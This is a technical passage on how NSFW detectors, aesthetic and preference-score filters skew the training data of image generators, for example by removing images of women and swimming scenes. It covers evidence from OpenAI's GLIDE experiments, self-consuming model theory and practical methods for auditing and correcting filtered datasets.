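*MONET* combines several filters in a large pipeline. It started with 2.9 billion image-text pairs, nearly all from two web collections, LAION and COYO. It first removed images from these two collections that were smaller than 512 by 512 pixels or had an aesthetic score below 5.0, which left about 91 million images, or 3% of the two collections. With the smaller sources, including 14 million generated images, and after a first round of deduplication, the pool had 121.1 million images.

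| Step | Images removed | Images left |
|---|---|---|
| LAION images missing from LAION's own safety-revised release | 1.29 million | 119.8 million |
| Three NSFW detectors | 1.19 million | 118.6 million |
| Duplicates and near-duplicates | 7.16 million | 111.5 million |
| Small images, stock-photo sites and watermarks | 7.64 million | 103.8 million |

The three detectors are Falconsai's, one from the dating company Bumble, and one built by the team's own company, Jasper. The team removed an image if any of them flagged it. It set the threshold for Jasper's detector by hand, used the developers' recommended threshold for Bumble's, and treated Falconsai's output as a yes or no.

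To examine the effect of the thresholds, *MONET* divided the scores of the Jasper and Bumble detectors into five bands, two below the threshold and three above it. The images in the highest band were too explicit to print. The band just above Jasper's threshold contained only mildly unsafe pictures. The band just above Bumble's contained the sculptures and paintings, so a higher Bumble threshold would have kept many of them. *MONET* doesn't report how many images were in that band or how many only one detector had flagged, so the number of wrong removals is unknown.

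The team also searched for misses by inspecting the 100 images most similar to each of a few known NSFW images, and found nothing harmful. This check is sensible, but it can only find misses that resemble the examples, and it doesn't estimate recall.

The size and aesthetic filters removed 97% of the two web collections, and the detectors later removed 1% of the images that reached them. If *MONET* has a skewed mix of styles, the aesthetic score is therefore a more likely cause than the detectors.

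### What the any-flag rule gains and costs

Suppose three detectors each have 70% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and that they make their mistakes independently of one another. All three miss an unsuitable image with a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%, so the any-flag rule has 97.3% recall. All three pass a suitable image with a probability of 0.99³, so the false positive rate is 3.0%. In the pool of 100,000 images, this and three other rules give:

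| Remove an image if | Unsuitable, removed | Unsuitable, kept | Suitable, removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One given detector flags it | 1,400 | 600 | 980 |
| Any of the three flags it | 1,946 | 54 | 2,911 |
| At least two flag it | 1,568 | 432 | 29 |
| All three flag it | 686 | 1,314 | 0 |

The any-flag rule is the best of the four if a miss is more than about eight times as bad as a wrong removal. Below that ratio, requiring two flags is better, unless a wrong removal is more than about 30 times as bad as a miss. Requiring two flags also produces fewer misses and fewer wrong removals than using a single detector.

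Real detectors do worse than this because they tend to make mistakes on the same images. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 unsuitable images are paintings and collages, and each detector catches only 10% of these but 85% of the rest. Each detector still has 70% recall overall, but the any-flag rule now misses 297 images instead of 54, so its recall falls from 97% to 85%.

When detectors share mistakes, wrong removals also fall mostly on particular kinds of image. Suppose 1,960 of the suitable images show swimwear, and each detector wrongly flags 40% of them but few other suitable images, so its overall false positive rate is still 1%. The any-flag rule then removes about 2,120 suitable images, fewer than the 2,911 in the table. But 1,537 of them show swimwear, which is 78% of all the swimwear images and nearly double the 40% that one detector would remove.

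### Detectors that share CLIP's view of an image

Two detectors that use the same CLIP model are especially likely to make the same mistakes. Both start from the same vector, and if that vector lacks the detail that makes a painting explicit, no classifier that uses only the vector can recover it.

This overlap is common. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists five detectors for comparison, three of which build on CLIP: LAION's classifier, Stable Diffusion's checker and Q16. The first two use the same CLIP version, ViT-L/14. According to Merchant and colleagues, the LAION aesthetic score uses it too. A pipeline that combines the three ViT-L/14 tools therefore applies all three filters to the same CLIP representation of each image.

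Detectors that share an encoder can still behave differently. For example, LAION's classifier and Stable Diffusion's checker have very different gender gaps. But a team would probably gain more by combining a CLIP-based detector with a different type, such as a body-part detector or a vision-language model, than with another CLIP-based one.

The detectors also need to cover the type of content being filtered. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that plain CLIP similarity caught 35% of violent images and a second CLIP-based classifier caught 16% of horror images. Adding such a detector to the any-flag rule adds its false positives but catches few additional images of the type it detects poorly.

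The only reliable way to find the error rates of a combination of filters is to measure it as a single filter on labelled images. The team can also label a sample of the images that one detector flagged and the others passed. If almost all of them are suitable, that detector does the dataset more harm than good, unless misses are very serious.

### Filters in sequence

Filters for different faults can overlap too. Merchant and colleagues report what each of their three filters would have removed from the 39.1 million images on its own:

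| Filter | Removes on its own |
|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 12.7 million |
| Brightness | 11.0 million |
| Text in the image | 3.3 million |

The first two filters left 19.9 million images. The text filter then removed only 0.8 million more, a quarter of what it would have removed from the full pool. Merchant and colleagues noticed that images with a lot of text often had low aesthetic scores, so the first filter had probably removed many of them.

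The text filter would seem hardly to matter in a log that lists only the removals at each step. If it ran first, it would remove four times as many images, but the final dataset would be the same. To judge the filters separately, a team has to score every image with every filter before removing any. If some filters are slow, the team can do this on a random sample.

Their brightness filter removed the brightest 28% of the images because many of them showed products on a white background. The same rule would presumably also remove snowy landscapes and pencil drawings on white paper, which it was not intended to exclude.

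Adding another filter doesn't always improve the data enough to justify discarding more of it. In *DataComp*, keeping the 30% of pairs with the best CLIP scores reduced a pool of 128 million to 38 million. A second filter, based on image content, reduced this to 14 million. Models trained on the smaller set did better on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition (29.7% accuracy instead of 27.3%), but their average over 38 tests stayed at 0.328. These models recognise images rather than generate them, so the trade-off may be different for a generator.

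### Weights in place of a threshold

A team can also keep every suitable image and give the better ones more influence on training, either by showing them to the model more often or by weighting them more heavily in the training loss.

One simple weight is

*w* = exp(β × *z*)

where *z* is the image's score in standard deviations from the average and β sets the strength. With β = 0.5, an image one standard deviation above the average counts 1.65 times as much as an average one, and an image one standard deviation below it counts 0.61 times as much. No image drops out entirely, so rare subjects and styles stay in the training data.

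Weights skew a dataset less than a threshold does mainly because a team can make them weak. If one group scores 0.3 standard deviations lower than another of equal size, weighting with β = 0.5 leaves it with 86% of the other group's influence. A threshold that keeps 30% of the higher-scoring group leaves the lower-scoring group with 68% as many images, but it also raises the average score much more. To match that increase, β would have to be about 1.16, and the lower-scoring group's influence would fall to 71%, hardly better than with the threshold.

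Weighting images is not suitable for NSFW filtering, since the model still learns from an explicit image with a low weight. The training code also has to support weighting, and storing and processing bad images costs money.

A team that publishes a dataset can leave part of the decision to its users by including the scores. Wang and colleagues published an NSFW score for every image and prompt in DiffusionDB so that researchers could choose their own thresholds. *MONET* includes the Bumble score only for the images that passed its filters, so its users can apply a stricter threshold but can't recover removed images, such as the sculptures.

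## What a skewed dataset does to the models trained on it

A filter's mistakes change the proportions of a dataset, and a model trained on that dataset then learns from those proportions. Anyone who knows the retention rates can calculate the change in proportions. Testing its effect on the model requires at least two models that differ only in their training data, and few teams have trained such a pair.

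### Women's share before and after filtering

In the audit by Leu and colleagues, LAION's NSFW classifier wrongly flagged 18.53% of the safe GCC images of women and 0.66% of those of men. If a team filtered those images with it, the numbers would change as follows:

| | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 4,037 | 7,069 | 36.3% |
| After filtering | 3,289 | 7,022 | 31.9% |

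Filtering reduces the set from 57 images of women for every 100 of men to 47, which lowers women's share from about 36% to about 32%. The effect depends on the detector and the images. Stable Diffusion's checker would lower women's share of the same set only slightly, to 36.0%. On MSCOCO, LAION's classifier would lower it from 31.1% to 30.1%.

This calculation is reliable for these photographs, but false positive rates may differ for generated images. The calculation also leaves out the images that a detector removes correctly. If women appear more often in the explicit images than in the rest of the pool, removing those images lowers women's share too, even if the detector makes no mistakes.

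A filter that removes few images can't change the overall proportions much. If it removes 1.2% of a pool in which half the images show women, their share can't fall below 49.4%, even if every removed image shows a woman. The loss can still be large within one subject, such as swimming, which matters because a text-to-image model learns what to draw for each word in a prompt.

### OpenAI's two GLIDE models

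OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes the best-known case of a filter that changed a model's output. Before training the image generator on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, OpenAI used its own classifiers to remove violent and sexual ones. It set the thresholds to miss as few of these as possible, reasoning that it could add data later but could not easily make a model forget what it had learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate the company's content policy.

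To check the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. When prompted for explicit or graphic images, the model trained on filtered data generally produced less explicit and less graphic ones. It also generated fewer women for some ordinary prompts. For "a ceo", the unfiltered model already generated more men than women, and the filtered model generated almost only men.

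OpenAI suggested two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and the classifiers may have been biased. It then counted words in the captions before and after filtering. Filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and that of "man" by 6%.

That difference is smaller than the pictures of CEOs suggest. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to 47.8% of their combined uses. Either the filters removed far more women from business pictures than from the rest of the data, or the model exaggerated a small change. OpenAI did not publish how many women and men appeared in the two models' pictures, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect for some prompts but not its average size.

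OpenAI later loosened its filters. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this enlarged the training dataset and reduced the model's bias against generating women. DALL·E 3 differs from DALL·E 2 in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of the two GLIDE models.

### How reweighting restored the proportions

For DALL·E 2, OpenAI kept the strict filters and gave the remaining images different weights in training. Its example is a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two thirds of the remaining images show cats. Counting every dog image twice restores the balance.

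Real images don't fall into two neat classes, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. The weight of an image is

*w* = *P*(unfiltered | image) / *P*(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The filter has made images of this type rarer.

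A classifier that learned the filter's exact rule would not correct the skew, because every image that passed the filter is in both datasets and would get the same weight. OpenAI therefore used a very simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model. It could recognise broad categories that had lost many images, but could not predict whether the filter would remove a particular image.

With the weights applied, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1% of their original values. After OpenAI trained the filtered GLIDE model further with the weights, it behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the biased examples.

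Reweighting restores the proportions of the original data, including any bias in that data. The unfiltered model also drew mostly male CEOs. Weights can't replace a type of image that the filter removed completely. If only a few images of a type remain, the model trains on those same few more often.

### Do models copy the proportions of their data?

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) compared the share of women in a dataset and in generated images for more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor" or "client". They used software to find people in LAION-400M and label the perceived gender of about 200 million of them. For each word, they took the images with that word in the caption that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share with women. They then generated 100 images for each word with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and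 1.4 and calculated the share of women in those.

The two shares had a correlation of 0.80. A straight line through the points explained 63% to 64% of the variation in the models' output. For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, the figure was 57% to 71%, depending on the test photographs. Curved lines explained only one to three percentage points more.

If a word appears mostly with men in the data, the model usually draws mostly men for it. But these figures measure how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is, so they don't show that a word with 30% women in the data gives 30% women in the output. Friedrich and colleagues note that earlier work found models often seem to exaggerate a bias only because the test prompts differ from the training captions. For example, if captions mention gender mainly when a CEO is a woman, captions that say only "CEO" will mostly accompany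 images of men.

The study also didn't change the data and retrain the generators, so other causes are possible. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a different dataset related to LAION-400M. It encodes prompts with a CLIP text network that OpenAI trained on other web data, which probably contained similar stereotypes. For race, the results were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't White.

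### Tuning video models on a preference score

Cai and colleagues did change one thing at a time, but they studied tuning instead of filtering. They trained a video generator further to raise a preference score for its frames. Then they asked it for videos of people without naming a gender, such as "an East Asian person" baking cookies, and had three vision-language models label the person's gender. The shares in the table are calculated from the published gender scores.

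| Score used for tuning | Gender gap in the score, in standard deviations | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | Men higher by 0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | Women higher by 0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | Women higher by 0.12 | 69% |
| Score built to favour men | Men higher by 1.53 | 98% |
| Score built to favour women | Women higher by 0.74 | 65% |

The last two rows are the best test. The team trained two scores on 2.94 million pairs of pictures that showed a man and a woman of the same ethnic group doing the same thing. One score learned to prefer the man in every pair and the other to prefer the woman. The same video generator produced 98% men when tuned with one score and 65% when tuned with the other.

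In every row, the videos shifted towards the gender that the score favoured. The size of the shift is much harder to predict, and a small gap in a score doesn't guarantee a small effect. HPSv2.1, with a gap of only 0.10, moved the videos slightly further towards women than the score with a gap of 0.74. In another comparison, videos from a closely related generator went from 88% men to 92% after it was tuned with HPSv2.1 and two other scores.

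The figures for ethnicity are less useful because some of the published values are impossible. They place a group more than 14.3 percentage points below an equal share, but with seven groups an equal share is only about 14.3%.

As with the experiments that changed the starting noise, a filter using the same score would probably have a weaker effect.

### Repeated training on selected images

Many generated images become training data for later models, often after people have selected them. For example, Midjourney, a commercial image generator, shows users four pictures for each prompt, and JourneyDB, a public dataset, contains the ones users chose to enlarge.

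Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if this continues for many rounds. In each round, the current model makes *K* images, someone picks one, and the next model learns from the winners. Every image *x* has a reward *r*(*x*), which can stand for a person's taste or a preference score. The chance that image *x*₁ wins is

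exp(*r*(*x*₁)) / (exp(*r*(*x*₁)) + … + exp(*r*(*x*_K)))

For two images, this is the formula that PickScore uses to predict a choice.

Suppose a model makes two kinds of image in equal numbers, and the first kind wins 60% of the time against the second. With *K* = 2, a quarter of the pairs contain only the first kind, a quarter only the second, and half contain one of each. The first kind therefore makes up 25% + 0.6 × 50% = 55% of the winners. If the next model copies that share, the following rounds give 60% and 65%. For a current share *s*, the next share is

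*s* + 0.2 × *s* × (1 − *s*)

The gain is largest when the two kinds are equally common. It becomes zero only when one kind has disappeared.

Ferbach and colleagues proved a general version of this. If *r*\* is the highest reward that the first model can reach, then

next average of exp(*r*) ≥ current average of exp(*r*) + (*K* − 1)/*K* × variance of exp(*r*) / exp(*r*\*)

The average reward rises as long as the images differ in reward. In the end, the model makes only images with the highest reward, in the same relative proportions as the first model did. For example, if 1% of the first model's images have the highest reward, the final model makes only that kind of image.

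The theorem depends on strong assumptions: each model must exactly copy the distribution of the selected images, the reward must never change, and the training data must include nothing else. The reward must also have an upper limit, and the first model must have some chance of producing images that reach it. Real models copy imperfectly, and no developer is known to train successive generations only on selected output, so the theorem shows the direction of the process but not how far a real model will move.

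Ferbach and colleagues also tried the process on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, a model generated 50,000 images and they kept 2,500, selected using a reward. When the reward was the probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. When the reward was instead a classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class, the proportions of the ten classes still diverged, presumably because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

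### How unfiltered data limits the drift

A gap of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups' scores can lead to retention rates of 30% and 20.5%, as in the earlier example of a strict threshold. Suppose each new model copies the proportions of its training data, and the same retention rates apply in every round. The table shows the lower-scoring group's share when the model learns only from filtered output and when half of its data always comes from an unfiltered, evenly split set.

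| Round | Only filtered output | Half unfiltered data |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 41% | 45% |
| 2 | 32% | 43% |
| 3 | 24% | 42% |
| 10 | 2% | 41% |

The group almost disappears when the training data is all filtered output. If half the data is unfiltered, the group's share levels off at about 41%, roughly the same as after one round of filtering with no unfiltered data.

The left column is close to a worst case. If the threshold is a fixed score and the new model learns to make only images above it, later rounds of filtering remove very little and the share stays near 41%. A filter that keeps the top 30% removes 70% of the images every round, so the share can keep changing.

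Ferbach and colleagues also proved a limit for mixed data. Let λ be the number of selected images for each image from a fixed reference set, and let the first model match that set. If λ is less than 1/(*K* − 1), then in every round

KL divergence from the reference set ≤ −log(1 − λ(*K* − 1))

The KL divergence measures how different two distributions are, and is 0 if they are identical. When people pick one of two images, the theorem's limit applies if less than half of the training data is selected output. When they pick one of four, it applies below a quarter. Above these shares, the theorem gives no limit, but it doesn't prove that the model collapses. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a mix with one selected image for every two real ones kept the ten classes roughly equal, while the average reward still rose.

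Ferbach and colleagues show that the reference set can be output from the first model instead of real photographs, so a team can stabilise later rounds by keeping its original unfiltered pool. Real photographs that have passed through the same filter are less helpful, because they have the same skew.

People's taste can also change as they see more generated images. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this to the theory by letting the reward drift towards whatever the model currently produces. Without reference data, the process can then end with almost any kind of image, and a kind with a large enough early advantage becomes dominant. With enough reference data, the outcome is the same whatever the starting point. A published PickScore model doesn't change, so the simpler theory fits it better. The newer theory applies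 if a team keeps retraining its score on users' latest choices.

### How much filtering reduces unsafe output

Filtering also has its intended effect. Friedrich and colleagues trained the same generator on about eight million generated images, varying the share that was unsafe. They tested each model with 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them written to provoke unsafe images.

| Unsafe images in the training data | Unsafe images in the output |
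|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Because the models differed only in their data, this is strong evidence that unsafe training images cause unsafe output. The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output in a dataset of eight million images and 26.2% in a dataset of one million. Filtering made no measurable difference for harmless prompts.

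Filtering helps less when the filter misses unsafe images. In a smaller test with 4,000 of the prompts, the rate was 20.0% with the original data, 18.4% with half of the unsafe images removed, and 15.6% with all of them removed. Removing half gave a little over a third of the full reduction.

A stricter filter, which also removed every image that any of four detectors had flagged, cut another 14.7% of the pool but lowered the rate of unsafe output only from 16.6% to 13.6%. The generator can apparently combine harmless elements into an unsafe picture. Replacing the text network with one that other researchers had trained to ignore unsafe concepts helped more, lowering the rate to 9.6%.

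Later training can undo part of the gain. Developers often finish a generator by training it on a small set of especially attractive pictures. When Friedrich and colleagues did this with about 3,000 images that all four detectors classified as safe, the rate for the cleanest model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, though it was still lower than for the other models after the same training.

Filtering didn't reduce image quality as measured by CLIP score, ImageReward or FID (how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones). But a model could generate fewer images of women and still score well on all three, so these results don't rule out skew.

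*Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) compares Stable Diffusion 1.5 with version 2.1, which was trained on NSFW-filtered data. Version 2.1 produced less sexual content for openly sexual prompts, but some still appeared, especially with prompts about art. The two versions also use different text encoders, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

### When missing 6% is too many

Child safety organisations recommend keeping images of children out of training data that includes adult sexual content, because a generator can combine the two. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested this filtering with more than 20 ways to detect children. The best found 94% of the pictures that showed a child, but also wrongly flagged 35% of those that showed people but no child. In a dataset of billions of images,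 the 6% of pictures of children that it missed would amount to millions.

The team trained generators from scratch with and without the filter, using a harmless substitute for the illegal content and keeping the settings, starting weights and data order the same. It concluded that current filters give limited protection if a company keeps control of its model, and none if the model's weights are public.

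Models trained on the filtered data were also worse at generating playgrounds, and they produced fewer young women for the prompts "woman" and "mother". The detector's many false positives may have contributed to this drop, if it often mistook young women for girls. This is one of the few controlled results in which a filter aimed at one group changed how a model depicted another.

### The missing comparison

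No one seems to have trained the same generator with and without either LAION's NSFW classifier or a PickScore threshold, and then counted who appears in the pictures. OpenAI's test used private classifiers, and Creţu and colleagues tested a filter used for a different purpose. *Who's in and who's out?* examined the filtered dataset but not the models trained on it. For preference scores, the evidence comes from tuning and from theory.

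Friedrich and colleagues have released their trained models and generated images for research, so some of the work may already be done. Two of the models were trained on 769,000 images each. One set was chosen by the strict rule with four detectors, and the other was drawn at random from images that a single detector had passed. Because the sets are the same size, a difference between the models can't come from the amount of data. Researchers could give both models prompts that name no gender, such as "a doctor" or "a person swimming", and count the women and men in the images.

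Researchers would need about 1,800 single-person images from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in women's share from 36.3% to 31.9%. They should also repeat the training, because two models trained on the same data can differ by chance. When Friedrich and colleagues repeated three of their training runs, the share of unsafe output changed by no more than 0.4 percentage points, but the share of women might vary more.

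## Checking a filtered dataset for skew and correcting it

A team can measure skew before it trains a model, as long as it still knows what the filters removed. The check has six steps:

1. Score every image with every filter before removing any, and log each removal.
2. Calculate retention rates by prompt, concept, style and perceived group, for each filter alone and for the whole chain.
3. Compare how often each word appears in the prompts before and after filtering.
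4. Look at images just above and just below each threshold.
5. Run the filters on a control set that should lose nothing.
6. Decide which losses were unintended, and correct those.

### Keep every score and a log of removals

The log needs one row for each generated image, with the prompt and its category, the generator's version and random seed, the score and version of every filter, the thresholds, and the final decision. For a million images, the log takes up about a gigabyte, far less than the images.

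Each image the team regenerates after a rejection needs its own row. Hoak and McDaniel replaced flagged texture images until every prompt had five, so the finished set would have looked complete if they hadn't recorded the flags.

A team that can't store all its rejected images can keep a random sample. It can usually recreate the rest from the prompt and seed if it still has the same generator and software. Suspected child sexual abuse material must not go into this archive.

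For slow filters, a random sample of several thousand images is enough to compare the larger groups.

### A retention table for 10,000 images

Suppose a team generates 10,000 images and applies an NSFW detector and an alignment score. The counts are invented. Each filter's column covers all 10,000 images, so an image that both filters reject appears in both columns.

| Subject | Before | NSFW detector rejects | Alignment score rejects | Both reject | Kept | Retention rate |
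|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 3,000 | 45 | 60 | 3 | 2,898 | 96.6% |
| Landscapes | 2,500 | 2 | 50 | 0 | 2,448 | 97.9% |
| Animals | 2,000 | 4 | 60 | 0 | 1,936 | 96.8% |
| Food and objects | 2,000 | 6 | 50 | 0 | 1,944 | 97.2% |
| Swimming | 500 | 80 | 25 | 5 | 400 | 80.0% |
| Total | 10,000 | 137 | 245 | 8 | 9,626 | 96.3% |

The filters remove only 3.7% of the pool, but swimming loses a fifth of its images. Most of that loss comes from the NSFW detector, which rejects 16% of the swimming images and 0.6% of the others.

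A group's share after filtering equals its share before filtering times its retention rate, divided by the overall retention rate. For swimming, this gives 5.0% × 80.0 / 96.3, or 4.2%. A team that looked only at shares could easily miss a drop of less than one percentage point.

Splitting the group further can reveal more skew. Suppose 250 of the swimming images show women and 250 show men, and the filters remove 80 of the women and 20 of the men. The retention rates are 68% for women and 92% for men, and women's share of the swimming images falls from 50% to 42.5%.

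Someone has to look at the rejected images to find out how many were removed by mistake. If the NSFW detector rejects 80 of 500 swimming images, 10 of those 80 are unsuitable, and the 420 it keeps are all suitable, then it has wrongly rejected 70 of the 490 suitable images, a false positive rate of 14% for swimming.

Retention rates for small groups are unreliable. If a filter keeps 16 of 20 watercolours, the retention rate is 80%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 58% to 92%. A team that checks 200 groups should also expect about ten to look unusual by chance at the 95% level. It can recheck the worst ones on a fresh batch of images.

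Sorting the table by group size also helps show whether the filter removes the largest share of images from groups that were already rare. *Who's in and who's out?* calls this "exclusion amplification". In the invented table, swimming is the smallest group and has the lowest retention rate.

### When software guesses gender or race

The prompt gives the intended subject and style of each image, but a prompt such as "a doctor" doesn't specify what the person should look like. Software can estimate a person's perceived gender, age or race, but it makes more mistakes for some groups than for others, and many tools recognise only two genders.

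Random labeling mistakes make a gap look smaller. If the software mislabels 10% of the women and 10% of the men in the swimming images, the measured retention rates are 70.4% and 89.6%, and the gap shrinks from 24 percentage points to 19. Mistakes that correlate with the filter's decisions can make the gap look larger, for example if the software labels men with long hair as women and the NSFW detector also tends to flag them.

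*Who's in and who's out?* used two labelling methods for this reason, though one compared CLIP vectors and so was not independent of the filter. With that method, 35% of images in the Black male group and 29% in the Black female group passed the filter. This gap was twice the one between all men and all women, so a table should include combinations of labels where the groups are large enough.

The team can label about 200 images from each group by hand to measure the software's error rate on the team's own images. Images without a recognisable face need a separate row, since the software found faces in only about 18,000 of 100,000 web images in the audit.

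### Comparing words with pointwise mutual information

A retention table covers only the groups that someone thought to list. Word counts can reveal other losses, such as a garment or a place. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) that Taylor and colleagues calculated for the LAION aesthetic score works for any filter:

PMI = log [*P*(word and kept) / (*P*(word) × *P*(kept))]

Before filtering, *P*(word) is the share of all prompts that contain the word. *P*(kept) is the overall retention rate, and *P*(word and kept) is the share of all the original prompts that contain the word and have an image that passed the filter.

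Suppose "bikini" appears in 150 of the 10,000 prompts, and the filters keep 90 of those images. Then *P*(word) is 0.015, *P*(word and kept) is 0.009 and *P*(kept) is 0.9626. With natural logarithms,

PMI = log [0.009 / (0.015 × 0.9626)] = log 0.623 = −0.47

Dividing *P*(word and kept) by *P*(word) gives the word's retention rate, which is 60% in this example, so PMI is the logarithm of the ratio of that rate to the overall retention rate. Images with "bikini" in the prompt were kept 62% as often as images overall.

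PMI also has an upper limit, which a word reaches if all its images survive. The limit is 0.04 for these filters and 1.20 for a filter that keeps 30% of a pool, so PMI values can't be compared between filters of different strictness. A word with no surviving images has a PMI of minus infinity, and the team should list such words separately.

Each PMI value should be reported with a count. In the LAION captions, Taylor and colleagues found the same PMI, −0.95, for "white" and for "Latino" and its variants. But "white" appeared in 9,617 of the high-scoring captions and the Latino terms in only 26, so a model has far fewer examples of the Latino terms to learn from.

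Someone also has to read a sample of the prompts to check what the words refer to. *Who's in and who's out?* dropped "white" and "black" from its word analysis because they mostly described clothes. The images may also differ from what the prompts asked for. To check the images themselves, a vision-language model can write new captions for them, and the same calculation can be run on those captions.

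### Images on both sides of a threshold

For each threshold, the team can draw 100 random images from just above it and 100 from just below, hide the scores, and ask people which images should stay. The two sets will often look much alike, so it is more useful to check whether one subject or style dominates the rejected set, as sculptures and paintings did for one of the detectors in *MONET*. Another 100 images from the far end of the scale can reveal mistakes the filter made with high confidence.

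*REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) shows how to publish such a check. It describes a dataset of 1.43 million real and generated images for testing software that recognises AI-generated pictures. For several of its filters, it charts the distribution of scores, marks the threshold and shows examples of rejected images, so readers can judge whether they agree with the filtering.

Gushchin and colleagues also report that their first set of filters kept 2.9 million of 13 million web images, or about 22%. They then generated new images from descriptions of the ones they had kept. A second stage reduced the combined pool of real and generated images from 10.6 million to 4.2 million.

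In that second stage, real and generated images had to meet the same limits for properties such as brightness and complexity. Otherwise, a difference in brightness could have revealed which images were generated. Generated images also had to score at least 6.5 out of 10 when a vision-language model assessed them on four questions, such as whether the image matched its prompt. About 8.4 million images in the pool were generated, so the second stage kept roughly 35% of the generated images and 59% of the real ones.

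The filters shown deal with quality and composition, such as clutter, collages and large blocks of text. A team can present an NSFW detector the same way by blurring the explicit images. It should choose the examples at random, since hand-picked ones can make any filter look good.

### A control set that should lose nothing

A control set contains images that every filter should keep, preferably from the same generator as the dataset. Good candidates are subjects that filters misjudged in earlier tests, such as fully dressed women, textures, doughnuts, abstract paintings and flat icons that match their prompts. Pairs of images that differ only in the person's gender or in style are also useful.

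The set needs enough images from each group. If 300 random images from one group all pass, the true removal rate for similar images is probably below 1%, by the 3/*n* rule. If only 20 are tested and all pass, the rate could still be as high as about 14%.

If a filter keeps a fixed percentage of images, the team should find the cutoff score in the real pool and apply it to the control set. Ranking the control images among themselves would reject some of them however good they were.

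The team can rerun a control set after every change of detector, threshold or software version and compare the results with those of the last run, but a control set can't measure recall.

### Correcting the loss of swimming images

A low retention rate doesn't need correcting if the team intended it, for example by removing pictures of children from a dataset that includes adult nudity.

The next table shows the effect of four corrections on the swimming images, which made up 5.0% of the pool and 4.2% of the filtered set. Human reviewers are assumed to restore every suitable image that the NSFW detector rejected, unless the alignment score rejects it too. Ten of the rejected swimming images are unsuitable, and all the other images that the detector rejected are suitable.

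| Correction | Swimming images | Their share | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 4.2% | None |
| Quota, by cutting the other subjects | 400 | 5.0% | 1,626 images of other subjects |
| Quota, by generating more | 486 | 5.0% | About 108 more images to generate and filter |
| Weight of 1.21 for each swimming image | 400 | 5.0% of the training weight | Training code that supports weights |
| Human review of the 137 flagged images | 465 | 4.8% | 23 to 69 minutes of one person's time |

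Human review doesn't quite reach 5%, but it is the only correction here that brings back images the detector wrongly removed. If the filter rejected most pictures of women in bikinis, extra images that pass the same filter will mostly show other swimmers. Quotas and weights restore the size of a group but not the variety within it. For a dataset this small, human review is the best choice.

### Quotas, ranking and weights

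Gushchin and colleagues used quotas to keep common subjects from crowding out rare ones. They sorted their images into 20 clusters by content and visual properties and took 55,000 from each for training. Their dataset scored higher on two measures of diversity than the others they compared, but the datasets differ in many other ways, so it's unclear how much the quotas contributed.

Equal quotas also change the proportions. They allot as many images to night scenes or aerial views as to ordinary outdoor photographs of people, which may not be what a team wants. Preserving the original mix requires matching each quota to the group's share before filtering. A quota for a group with few good images may also admit poor ones, and quotas for gender or race depend on labels, some of which are wrong.

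Ranking images only against others from the same prompt keeps every prompt in the dataset and needs no labels for the people shown, but the team has to generate several candidates for each prompt. The ranking can also improve quality, since people usually preferred the image PickScore chose from a prompt's candidates to the one CLIP chose.

A team could keep a score from favouring men or women within a prompt by ranking the images of women and men separately and keeping the best of each. This only works if the candidates include both. If a generator shows women in only 10% of its pictures of a certain job, a set of four candidates has a 34% chance of including at least one woman.

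Reweighting has the strongest evidence of the three, because OpenAI tested it on a trained model and found that it undid much of the filter's skew. It works poorly if the filter leaves very few images. If a filter keeps 10 of 500 images, each one needs a weight of about 50 to make up for those removed, and the model may memorise the 10 images.

### A second look at borderline images

Human review takes longer for a larger pool. In the earlier example of 100,000 images, the band between the two thresholds contained 4,320 images, which would take one person 12 to 36 hours to review. A vision-language model could check the band first, so that people would review only the images where its result differed from the detector's. Liu and colleagues labelled their generated images in a similar way.

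Reviewers disagree about borderline images, and a second detector that uses the same version of CLIP may repeat the first one's errors. Reviewers who look only at flagged images can restore the suitable ones but won't find unsuitable images that the detector missed.

### Retraining the score

A team can also correct the score itself with new human labels. Pham and colleagues developed a way to do this when people have labelled only some of the image pairs and a vision-language model has labelled all of them. Their training loss is

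average over all pairs of *L*(automatic label) + average over human-labelled pairs of [*L*(human label) − *L*(automatic label)]

*L* is the ordinary training loss for a given label. The second average estimates how much error the automatic labels introduce into training, and is zero if those labels are perfect. If people have labelled a random quarter of the pairs, each human correction counts four times, because it also stands for three pairs that no person has labelled.

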